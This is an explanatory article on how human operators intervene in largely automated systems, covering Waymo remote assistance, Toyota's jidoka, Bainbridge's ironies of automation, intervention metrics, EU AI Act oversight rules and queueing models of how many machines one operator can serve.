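# Human operator intervention in largely automated AI systems

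## What operators still do in automated systems

Human operator intervention is the work people do to keep a largely automated system running, or to change what it does, while it operates. The system handles nearly all of the task alone, and a person steps in occasionally. An operator here is anyone whose job includes watching such a system, answering its requests or stopping it. Robotaxis, delivery robots, factory robots, software agents that write code and the computing clusters companies use to train AI models all have operators.

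Robotaxis run by the company Waymo treat a traffic light that has gone dark in a power cut as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, the car first sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, as Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission. The car stands still until an agent replies, and crosses once the agent confirms. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D rendering of what the software has detected and rewind the recent footage.

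The car's software already had a workable plan, and the agent only approved it. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company began to cut them back after a backlog of requests built up during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The agent's click still counts as an intervention, because the car would not have moved without it.

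### The four acts

Most of what operators do comes down to four acts: clearing a fault, answering a question, approving a step and stopping the process.

Clearing a fault means returning the machine to a state in which it can continue. A factory worker pulls out a jammed part, or a roadside crew fetches a robotaxi that cannot restart by itself. Answering a question means giving the machine information it lacks. Waymo gives the example of a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones, where the car's software sends a query about which lane the cones close. When asked to approve a step, the operator accepts or rejects a plan the machine has already formed, as at the dark signal. An AI agent's request for this kind of permission before it acts is called an approval prompt.

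An operator has to look at traffic cones to say which lane they close, but can press "yes" to a request for approval without looking at anything. The difference between a question and an approval therefore matters for the operator, although it is small when a question comes with one suggested answer, which makes it nearly a request for approval.

Stopping differs from the other three acts in that the operator often has to initiate it without a request. Someone has to notice that the machine is doing the wrong thing even though it reports no problem.

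### From looms to control rooms

This division of labour is older than computers. A simple power loom keeps weaving after a thread breaks, turning out damaged cloth until someone notices, so someone has to watch it. In the 1890s Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor who founded the Toyota Group, built a power loom that halted when the weft (the crosswise thread) broke or ran out. The model his firm sold in 1905 also halted when a warp (lengthwise) thread broke. According to its instruction manual, as summarised in Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, the loom no longer needed constant watching, so one operator could run several.

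With the halting device, the weaver no longer had to keep watch but still made the repairs. Toyota later made this a general principle called jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". When a machine detects an abnormality, it stops and lights up a display board called an andon, and people respond only then. Workers can also stop the line themselves by pulling a cord.

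Toyota requires its engineers to do a job thoroughly by hand before they automate it, because they have to know what an abnormality looks like before they can build a machine that detects it. This is easy with a thread, which is either broken or whole. It is much harder with traffic cones, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a lane closure might look odd.

Stopping the line also reduces output. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Line Stop* contrasts Toyota's practice with that of mass producers, who try to keep their lines running even when they know of defects. Many manual lines limit the lost output by delaying the stop. After a worker pulls the cord, the line runs to the end of the current work cycle and stops there only if nobody has fixed the problem.

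During the twentieth century, refineries, chemical works and power stations adopted central control rooms, where a few operators used readings of pressure, temperature and flow to supervise equipment they could no longer see or hear. A loom can safely stop when something goes wrong, but a reactor that loses its cooling is dangerous, and shutting down a large plant is itself a delicate operation. The process therefore usually keeps running while an alarm alerts the operator, who has to work out what is wrong as conditions change. Robotaxis stop and signal for help as looms do, but stopping can be dangerous, as it is in a large plant, because they may be in traffic.

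### Four design choices

Four choices describe any role of this kind: who starts the contact, whether the machine waits for an answer, whether the answer is advice or a command, and what the machine does if no answer comes. The table shows these choices for a factory machine built on Toyota's principle, a Waymo robotaxi and a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The coding agent in the table uses a common cautious setting that makes it prompt the user before running any risky command.

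| | Factory machine | Robotaxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact? | The machine, by stopping, or a worker with the cord | The car | The agent, with an approval prompt; the user can also interrupt |
| Does the machine wait? | Yes | For some requests | Yes, at each prompt |
| Advice or command? | Command | Advice, which the software can reject | A yes or no is a command; written guidance leaves room for interpretation |
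| What if no answer comes? | It stays stopped | It may find its own way out, or stand still until a crew arrives | The session sits idle |

The factory column is simple because stopping a machine loses little besides production. Toyota can therefore require that work not resume until someone has resolved the problem.

The robotaxi's column is less fixed. While a request is open, the car's software keeps processing sensor data, and a change on the road can remove the difficulty before anyone replies. Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without assistance. At the dark signal, however, the car waited. One vehicle can therefore have different settings for different kinds of request, so a description of the human role in a robotaxi fleet may be true for only some of them.

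Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The software evaluates each suggestion and may refuse it, which protects against an agent who has overlooked a cyclist. But in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated after the blackout that the software might reject everything the agents recommended, leaving the car stuck. Treating the operator's input as advice rather than a command can therefore stop operator errors from reaching the road, but it can also let the software's errors persist after an operator tries to correct them.

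An automated car needs a default action for when its request for help goes unanswered. Under industry guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), a car that meets circumstances beyond its design should enter a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. Smith doubts that every stop counts as one. On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over, while a level 4 car can reach a safe state by itself. Smith would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while awaiting help, but he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. On this view, what a car does when a request goes unanswered helps determine whether it is driverless, and Smith has pressed for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state.

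When a coding agent asks for approval, it waits for the user to respond, so a programmer who goes to lunch during a prompt comes back to an unfinished task and an intact computer. The user can also change a setting to let the agent run more commands without asking. For those commands, the user no longer gives approval and instead has to watch for problems without being prompted.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

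On public roads, whether a remote person counts as a driver depends partly on whether they advise the vehicle or command it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the common reference, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It comes from SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation most regulators use. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when some event calls for it, so that the trip can continue, while the vehicle still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of that task in real time, by braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear, and has the authority to overrule the software. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.

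Standards bodies even define "remote" differently. For SAE, a remote driver can be someone in the back seat or standing beside the car with a key fob. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses the word only for people beyond visual line of sight, and it also counts advice to passengers and other road users as remote assistance.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, doubts that companies keep the two roles as separate as the definitions suggest. Waymo had told a US Senate committee that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. One of SAE International's examples gives him some support. A car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees on camera that the object is an empty bag and instructs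 the car to proceed. SAE classifies this as assistance, although recognising objects is part of driving.

The example arguably still counts as assistance because the car is standing still, so little is lost if the assistant takes ten seconds longer. A usable test is then whether a late answer could cause a crash. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay of its connection at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between a scene and an overseas agent's response, not counting the agent's thinking time. That would matter a great deal for steering around a pedestrian but hardly at all for reading cones. Waymo nevertheless requires all of these agents to hold driver's licences.

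### Counting interventions

Two quantities describe how much work a system creates for its operators. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per stated unit of work, such as a kilometre, a delivery, a session or a running hour. Servicing time is the operator time that one intervention takes, from picking it up to releasing the machine. Engineers often invert the rate and report the average time between interventions. The number of machines one operator can look after depends on both.

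Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment have a long habit of counting such things, under a standard called E10 that their trade association, SEMI, first published in 1986. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, set out its central distinction. An assist is an unplanned interruption that ends when a person or a host computer resumes the machine from outside, with no replacement of parts except specified consumables and no further departure from the machine's operating specification. Every other unplanned interruption is a failure. Interrupts are the two added together, so the mean times between interrupts (MTBI), assists (MTBA) and failures (MTBF) obey

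1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF.

Weidman quotes a specification of one failure every 250 hours for his company's equipment. If such a machine also needed an assist every 10 hours (an invented figure), it would have 4 failures and 100 assists in 1,000 hours, or one interrupt every 9.6 hours. A buyer who sees only the 250-hour figure learns almost nothing about how often someone has to walk over to the machine.

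Assists and interventions overlap but are not the same. If the host computer restarts the machine, that is an assist with no human involved. If a technician replaces a broken pump, that is an intervention, but E10 records a failure rather than an assist. E10's repair time also differs from servicing time because it measures elapsed hours and excludes maintenance delays. Two technicians working together for an hour therefore add one hour to the repair time and two to the operators' workload.

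SEMI completely rewrote E10 in 2012 and again in 2014, after Weidman's talk. The abstract of E10-0422, which SEMI lists as the current edition, mentions mean time, cycles and work between failures, but not assists. Anyone who quotes a figure for assists "according to E10" should therefore say which edition they mean.

"Work" was added to the list in 2021. Sun explained in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* that companies wanted better measures for subsystems, so a laser's failures can now be counted per pulse and a radio-frequency generator's per hour of output. It can also be unclear which hours to count. Chemicool's *Definition of Mean Time Between Assists (MTBA)* reproduces an older industry definition that divides only the hours in which the machine was producing by the number of assists. If a machine produces for 100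 of the 168 hours in a week and needs 10 assists, its mean time between assists is 10 hours by that definition and 16.8 hours if all hours are counted.

The number of interventions also depends on what counts as one. California counts a robotaxi "stoppage event" only when a car has stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, so the count omits a question that an agent answers in 20 seconds. Waymo objects that, without expert review of each stop, no one can be certain that the help was necessary. The time threshold makes the count too low, while including unnecessary help makes it too high.

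The same intervention log can make a fleet seem more or less dependent on operators, depending on the denominator. In February 2026, Waymo reported over four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 16 km of driving per ride. A hypothetical smaller fleet with the same ratio might drive 16,000 km, complete 1,000 trips and record 200 interventions in a week. It would average one intervention per 80 km, and the company could truthfully advertise that its cars drive almost 99% of their kilometres without one. It would also average one intervention for every five trips, which sounds like a service that still needs a lot of help. If the cars average 20 km/h, they run for 800 hours, and each car needs someone about once every four hours. If each intervention takes 30 seconds, the week's total is 100 minutes of operator time.

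The per-trip figure also does not show how interventions are spread across trips. The 200 interventions might fall on 200 different trips, or 60 trips might account for all of them, in which case 94% of passengers would have had an undisturbed ride. Comparisons between kinds of machine are even more misleading, because trip lengths differ. A delivery robot that also needs help once per 80 km, but whose average delivery is 2 km long, needs it on at most one delivery in 40. The robot therefore looks eight times better than the robotaxi per trip, even though both need help equally often per kilometre.

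## Why automating most of a task leaves work for people

Even when a machine needs human intervention only once every 80 km, removing that last intervention is hard, and the person who handles what remains can end up with a more difficult job than before. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the best-known explanation of both problems. It is mainly about chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

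### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates every task that can be reduced to rules, leaving the operator with whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate". These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection rather than ones chosen because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

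The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over or call someone when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises because the system is automated. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice again, unable to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without practice. Yet the operator takes over only when something is already wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

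Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

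Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes those decisions better than they do. The computer works faster and considers more variables, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how reliable it is when checking them. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

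Designers automate the tasks they can specify, so the tasks left over are the ones nobody could specify. It does not follow that these tasks are difficult for people, and that claim could turn out to be false. For example, deciding which lane a row of cones closes is hard to program but easy for most drivers.

The argument about checking also rests mostly on logic, but it assumes that checking a decision takes the same abilities as making it, which is often untrue. For example, someone who could never schedule a refinery's production can still see that a tank is about to overflow. The assumption holds better where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. Bainbridge mentions a study, described by A. R. Ephrath in a 1980 talk, in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

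Bainbridge relied on other people's studies for her empirical claims about the loss of skill and the half-hour limit. She also made the empirical claim that operators stop monitoring properly once a system has run well for a long time. Researchers now call this automation complacency and have since measured it in experiments. How fast a skill fades must depend on whether the operator uses it elsewhere. A robotaxi agent who drives to work keeps some practice at reading roads, but a reactor operator cannot practice running a reactor outside the job. The first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later operators would never acquire those skills.

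Bainbridge recommended that a machine shut itself down where this is simple and cheap, as Toyoda's loom did. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot make one reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. That leaves processes that cannot safely stop but give a person some minutes to act, where the ironies of automation are worst. For those, she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or else practice on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She knew of one plant where night-shift operators arranged their own practice by switching the process to manual when no manager was there.

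### Four functions a machine can take over

Bainbridge divided a plant's work by mode of operation, so that normal running might be automatic and start-up manual. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

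When a robotaxi reaches roadworks, its cameras capture the scene, its software identifies a row of cones, the software or a person decides which lane is open, and the car steers. Only the decision may need a person. The usual scale for automating decisions has ten levels, from the computer offering no help to the computer acting without regard to anyone. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, as the Waymo car did at the dark traffic signal. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead, so moving a car from level 5 to level 6 means it no longer waits for a busy operator to approve.

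The main claim of Parasuraman and colleagues' framework is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge each level of automation first by its effect on mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

The framework makes fairly definite predictions about the work that remains. If the machine gathers and analyses information but a person still decides, that person keeps practising decisions, though only on the facts the machine displays. If the machine also decides, the person is left to approve or to watch, and Bainbridge's difficulties apply in full. If a factory machine detects its own jam but cannot clear it, the worker only has to pull out the part. That worker does not have to watch the machine for long periods, and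 gets regular practice if jams are common. Two machines with the same intervention rate can therefore give their operators quite different jobs. The framework does not predict how often any of this work will come up, which requires looking at why companies keep people at all.

### Reasons for keeping a person

Bainbridge expected automated systems to keep human operators partly because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product justified. Suppose an operator who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to resolve an unusual situation, at a cost of $1, and engineers would need $200,000 to make the machine handle it alone. The savings would cover that expense after 200,000 occurrences. A fleet that meets the situation once a day would take more than 500 years to reach that number, while a fleet that meets it 1,000 times a day would take 200 days. Large fleets should therefore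 automate cases that small ones leave to staff. Engineers also have reason to deal with the most common cases early, so each later fix tends to save less.

The operator's pay also matters. The economist James Bessen (2016) pointed out in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that a file clerk may do more routine arithmetic than an accountant, yet a company gains more by automating the accountant's because the accountant's time is worth more. By the same reasoning, a company that hires remote agents where wages are low has less reason to make its machines independent of them. This assumes that engineers fix one situation at a time. Automation becomes more worthwhile if retraining a model removes hundreds of rare problems at once.

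Bainbridge's other reason was that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The European Union has put a similar view into law in its AI Act. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to

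- understand the system's limits and monitor its operation,
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output,
- interpret that output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it, and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

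Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

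The same regulation removed machinery, including most factory robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act has always left motor vehicles to their own approval rules, and Annex III does not list writing software among its uses. Article 14 therefore explains very little about why robotaxis, factory robots and coding agents have operators today.

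Where a requirement for human oversight does apply, people may be unable to meet it. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a person assigned to monitor a superior system will monitor it badly, and knowing about automation bias does not remove it. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Companies may also keep operators for liability reasons, since an operator who approved a step can be held responsible for it, whether or not the approval made the step safer.

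People also provide physical help, such as pulling out a jammed part or fixing a robotaxi's flat tyre. A second machine could do some of this work, but it would have faults of its own. Unlike a remote agent, a repair crew has to be nearby, so a company that opens in a new city needs people there even if they have little to do.

Interventions can also supply training data. When an operator corrects a machine, the log can record the situation, what the model was about to do and what the person chose instead. These examples are valuable because they come from situations the model handles badly. Approvals that operators give without looking are not reliable training data. The better the model learns from corrections, the fewer it needs, so this reason for keeping operators weakens as the model improves.

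### Jobs that did disappear

Most of these reasons could weaken with time, and some people expect operators to disappear once the machines are good enough. Elevators are the best evidence for that view. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Many had vanished, often because demand for the service had declined, as with boarding-house keepers, or because the technology had become obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He found only one occupation, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation.

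Early lift operators controlled the car's speed and direction by hand, brought it level with the floor and worked the doors. An engineer at the lift manufacturer Otis, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Henn (2015), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, dates the automatic lift to around 1900. The two accounts probably describe different machines. Gray (2023) explains in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that the first operatorless lifts went into private homes and small apartment buildings, and that passengers had to open and close the doors themselves.

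The number of operators in the United States grew for decades after the invention, from about 25,000 in 1910 to 97,000 in 1950, according to the Census Bureau. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Passengers needed some persuading to ride without an operator. Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice to guide them in 1954, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, and Henn credits a red stop button and an emergency phone with calming them.

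Lifts began to level themselves and operate their own doors, and passengers began to choose their own floors. But some of the operator's work went to the person who answers the lift's phone and the mechanic who frees people from a stuck car. British lifts must still have a permanent two-way link to a rescue service. Lifts no longer have attendants, but people still have to intervene, though very rarely. Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* uses the lift as a precedent for driverless cars and also mentions the phone. The comparison is generous to driverless cars, because a lift runs along one line in a closed shaft.

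Telephone switchboards followed a similar course. By 1950 an operator plugged and unplugged several hundred connections an hour, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020), which describes the slow spread of automatic switching as somewhat puzzling. But when telephone companies did convert, smaller American cities typically moved all their subscribers to dial telephones at once, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* reports. Some of the work moved elsewhere. Callers did their own dialling, and Bessen notes that the country ended up with fewer telephone operators but more receptionists.

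A few factories run with almost no people. They are called "lights-out" factories because a production line needs no lighting when nobody works beside it. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run lines that build robots unattended for weeks at a time. People still deliver materials and repair broken equipment, but they can do this at scheduled times.

In all these cases, engineers could specify the whole task as a floor, a telephone number or a drawing of a part. The machines worked in surroundings their owners controlled, and stopping them was usually safe. Passengers, callers or the next day shift could do the leftover work. A robotaxi meets almost none of these conditions. A coding agent can usually stop without harm, but a user's request seldom states the whole task.

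Those who expect the role to disappear can reasonably argue that Bainbridge's leftovers are tasks for which a designer cannot write the rules, whereas a learned model can pick up a task from examples. The leftovers can therefore shrink without anyone having worked out how the task is done. Bessen's comparison ends in 2010, before this kind of model had spread far, and he allowed that new AI might one day automate whole jobs. He also gave a reason for caution about such forecasts. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with machine-learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants and couriers, but none of these occupations had disappeared three years later.

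### Rate times volume

Even if each machine needs less and less help, the total amount of help can grow. With an intervention rate *r* and a volume of work *V*, the total number of interventions is

N = r × V.

The total number of interventions rises whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the intervention rate falls. The hypothetical fleet that drove 16,000 km a week needed one intervention every 80 km, or 200 in all. If its software improves to need help only once every 800 km, but the fleet drives twenty times as far, the weekly total doubles to 400. A company whose volume doubles each year has to halve its intervention rate each year to keep the total constant.

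Operator time equals r × V × s, so it also depends on the servicing time *s*. If engineers remove the quick cases first, the average remaining case takes longer. If *s* rises from 30 seconds to two minutes in the example, operator time goes from 100 minutes a week to 800, even though the cars have become ten times more independent.

Bessen reports that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. If weavers' hours stayed about the same, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Automation caused much of that growth by making cloth cheap, which led people to buy far more of it.

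This works only if demand responds strongly to price. Let *ε* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If labour were the only cost, price would fall in proportion to *r*, volume would vary as r^(−ε), and total labour as r^(1−ε). Total labour would then grow as *r* fell if *ε* were above 1, and shrink if *ε* were below 1.

Remote agents, however, are probably a small part of the cost of a robotaxi ride. If they made up 5% of the cost, halving the intervention rate would lower the fare by 2.5% at most. Even with a price elasticity of 2, ridership would grow by only about 5%, and total interventions would fall by almost half. The total would rise only if ridership also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper cars or permission to operate in more cities.

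If the share of cases that need a person falls far enough, the total amount of human work can shrink even as volume grows. American cities kept building tall buildings after 1950, but the number of lift operators collapsed because lift rides, which had always required an attendant, almost never needed a person anymore.

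## How many machines one operator can serve

The number of operators a fleet needs depends on when requests arrive as well as on total operator time, which is the number of interventions multiplied by the servicing time for each. One person can easily handle 100 minutes of requests a week if they arrive one at a time, but if they all arrive in the same 15 minutes, most of the machines will have to wait.

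### Utilisation

The simplest calculation ignores waiting. Let *N* now stand for the number of machines, *a* for the average time a machine runs before it needs help, and *s* for the servicing time. If the machines spend little time stopped, the operator's utilisation, the share of time that interventions take up, is roughly

utilisation = N × s / a.

*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to robots that learn difficult tasks by practising the reverse. For example, one learned program puts a disk onto a rod and another takes it off, so each resets the scene for the other. An operator steps in when the automatic reset fails, which happened in 5% to 20% of cycles, depending on the task. On a test-tube task, one robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of operator time. Ten such robots would occupy one operator 30.8% of the time (10 × 42 / 1,365).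 The same calculation gives 23.6% for a task with a computer mouse, 22.3% for one with a brush and 8.5% for the disk.

Qiao and colleagues estimated these figures for ten robots from measurements of one, without running ten together. They note that an average does not limit how long a robot might wait or how many might need help at once. The disk estimate is also based on only 21 seconds of recorded operator work, so one awkward reset could have doubled it.

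### Fan-out

Robotics researchers usually turn the question around and ask how many robots would fill an operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it stays acceptably effective after the operator last attended to it. They compare this with the interaction time the operator needs to get it going again. A robot then demands a fraction of the operator's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

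fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

A robot that runs for 60 minutes and then needs two minutes of help has a fan-out of 31. While the operator serves one robot, the other 30 are running.

Designers still use the formula to size fleets. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, pilots took about 51 seconds to replan a route, 38 to take manual control and 5 to launch a recharged drone. Each drone needed one of these interventions every 263 seconds on average. Because roughly half of the interventions were launches, the figures work out to around ten drones per pilot. A pilot who had to replan several routes in a row could handle fewer.

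Fan-out is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, which raises its neglect time even though it gets less done. Neglect time also depends on trust, because people who doubt a robot intervene sooner than necessary.

A more basic difficulty is that interaction time grows with the number of robots. The operator has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express the plan through the controls. Planning takes about as long with thirty robots as with three, but choosing and understanding take longer. Software can do the choosing, though not always well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so in a windstorm it often shows trees moving in the wind. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding each new situation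 is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

One can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team stops getting more done. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood explain how to measure it and relate it to the time a robot stays active. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), users in their study sent simulated robots to search an area, and performance levelled off at about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, so eight is not a general limit.

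The formula also leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A machine waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention.

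To measure both kinds of wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. The lowest level gave them a table of times and targets, and the highest armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and unnoticed problems caused 264. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% at the highest level of automation and by up to 67% at the others.

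People at the second-highest level had a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each level had only three people, so the exact percentages mean little. The wide margin by which unnoticed problems outweighed queues is more convincing, because it held in both the quiet and the busy sessions.

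### The machine interference model

The corrected formula requires the waiting time, which depends on the number of machines. Queueing theory can give the part of the wait that occurs because the operator is busy. The relevant model is called machine interference, because machines that share a repairer delay each other. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2004) describes the standard version, in which *N* machines break down randomly and independently, and a repairer fixes them one at a time in the order they stopped.

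Suppose *n* machines are stopped. The other *N* − *n* are running and each makes a request every *a* minutes on average, so new requests arrive at a rate of (*N* − *n*)/*a*. The operator clears them at a rate of 1/*s*. Over a long period, the fleet must go from *n* stopped machines to *n* + 1 as often as it comes back. If P(n) is the share of time with *n* machines stopped, then

P(n) × (N − n)/a = P(n+1) × 1/s,

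and therefore

P(n+1) = (N − n) × (s/a) × P(n).

This gives every P(n) as a multiple of P(0), and because the shares must add up to 1, it also fixes P(0). The operator is idle only when nothing is stopped, so utilisation is 1 − P(0). Requests must also come in as fast as the operator clears them, which gives

machines running = utilisation × a/s.

Finally, each machine goes through a cycle of running, waiting and being served. The average wait is therefore

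wait = N × s / utilisation − a − s.

If twenty robots each need help once per running hour and each request takes two minutes to service, the simple formula gives an offered load of 20 × 2/60, or 67%. The operator is busy only 62% of the time, because a stopped robot makes no new requests. On average, 18.6 robots are running, and a request waits 2.5 minutes before the operator picks it up.

The operator is idle more than a third of the time, yet 59% of requests arrive while the operator is already serving another robot. Five or more robots are stopped at once about 5.5% of the time. The table shows the results for smaller and larger fleets of the same robots.

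| Robots | Operator busy | Robots running | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38% | 11.4 | 1.0 minutes |
| 20 | 62% | 18.6 | 2.5 minutes |
| 31 | 89% | 26.6 | 7.9 minutes |
| 40 | 99% | 29.6 | 19 minutes |

One operator can handle 30 requests an hour, and each running robot makes one request an hour, so no more than 30 robots can run on average, however many the company buys. Going from 31 robots to 40 adds only three running robots and more than doubles the wait.

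The fan-out of these robots is also 31. Sztrik derives the same expression, 1 + a/s, as the "saturation number", the largest number of machines that could avoid delaying each other if every running time and every repair took exactly the average time. The operator could then serve the robots in a fixed order and none would wait. With random times, 31 robots wait almost eight minutes per request.

Cummings and Mitchell's corrected formula gives a lower number, about 17 robots, if the operator notices every request immediately. With 17 robots, the queue adds about 1.8 minutes to each request, and the formula gives 60 / (2 + 1.8) + 1, which is again about 17. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator would reach that level with 23 of these robots.

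One operator can serve 12 of these robots if the average wait is limited to one minute, 17 by the corrected formula, 22 at 70% utilisation and 31 by the original formula. I think the wait is the most useful limit, because a company can compare it with the cost of a stopped machine. A robot that packs boxes can stand still for eight minutes at little expense, unlike a car in a traffic lane.

### Several operators sharing a queue

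Suppose a company has 80 of these robots and four operators. If each operator looks after a separate group of 20, the average wait is 2.5 minutes, as before. If all four take requests from one shared queue, the average wait falls to about 24 seconds. With separate groups, a robot often waits for its own operator while another operator has nothing to do.

*Machine-repairmen problem*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example with a heavier load. A factory has sixty machines and ten repairers, and each machine makes one part per day of running time. If each repairer looks after six machines, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. Output rises to 37.4 if the repairers work in pairs that share twelve machines, to 39.1 if they work in groups of five, and to 39.7 if all ten share all sixty machines. The repairers could not keep more than 40 machines running even if they were always busy, so groups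 of five achieve most of the possible gain.

The calculation leaves out a drawback of larger pools. An operator who serves 80 robots knows each of them less well than one who serves 20, and may take longer to understand what has gone wrong. The shared queue in the robot example would lose its advantage if it raised servicing time enough. Operators who repair machines by hand also have to walk or drive to them, which limits how far apart the machines in a pool can be.

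Remote operation centres for vehicles also often divide the work by role. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to remote operators, who each handle one vehicle at a time. This matches the queueing model, in which an operator serving one machine is unavailable to the rest.

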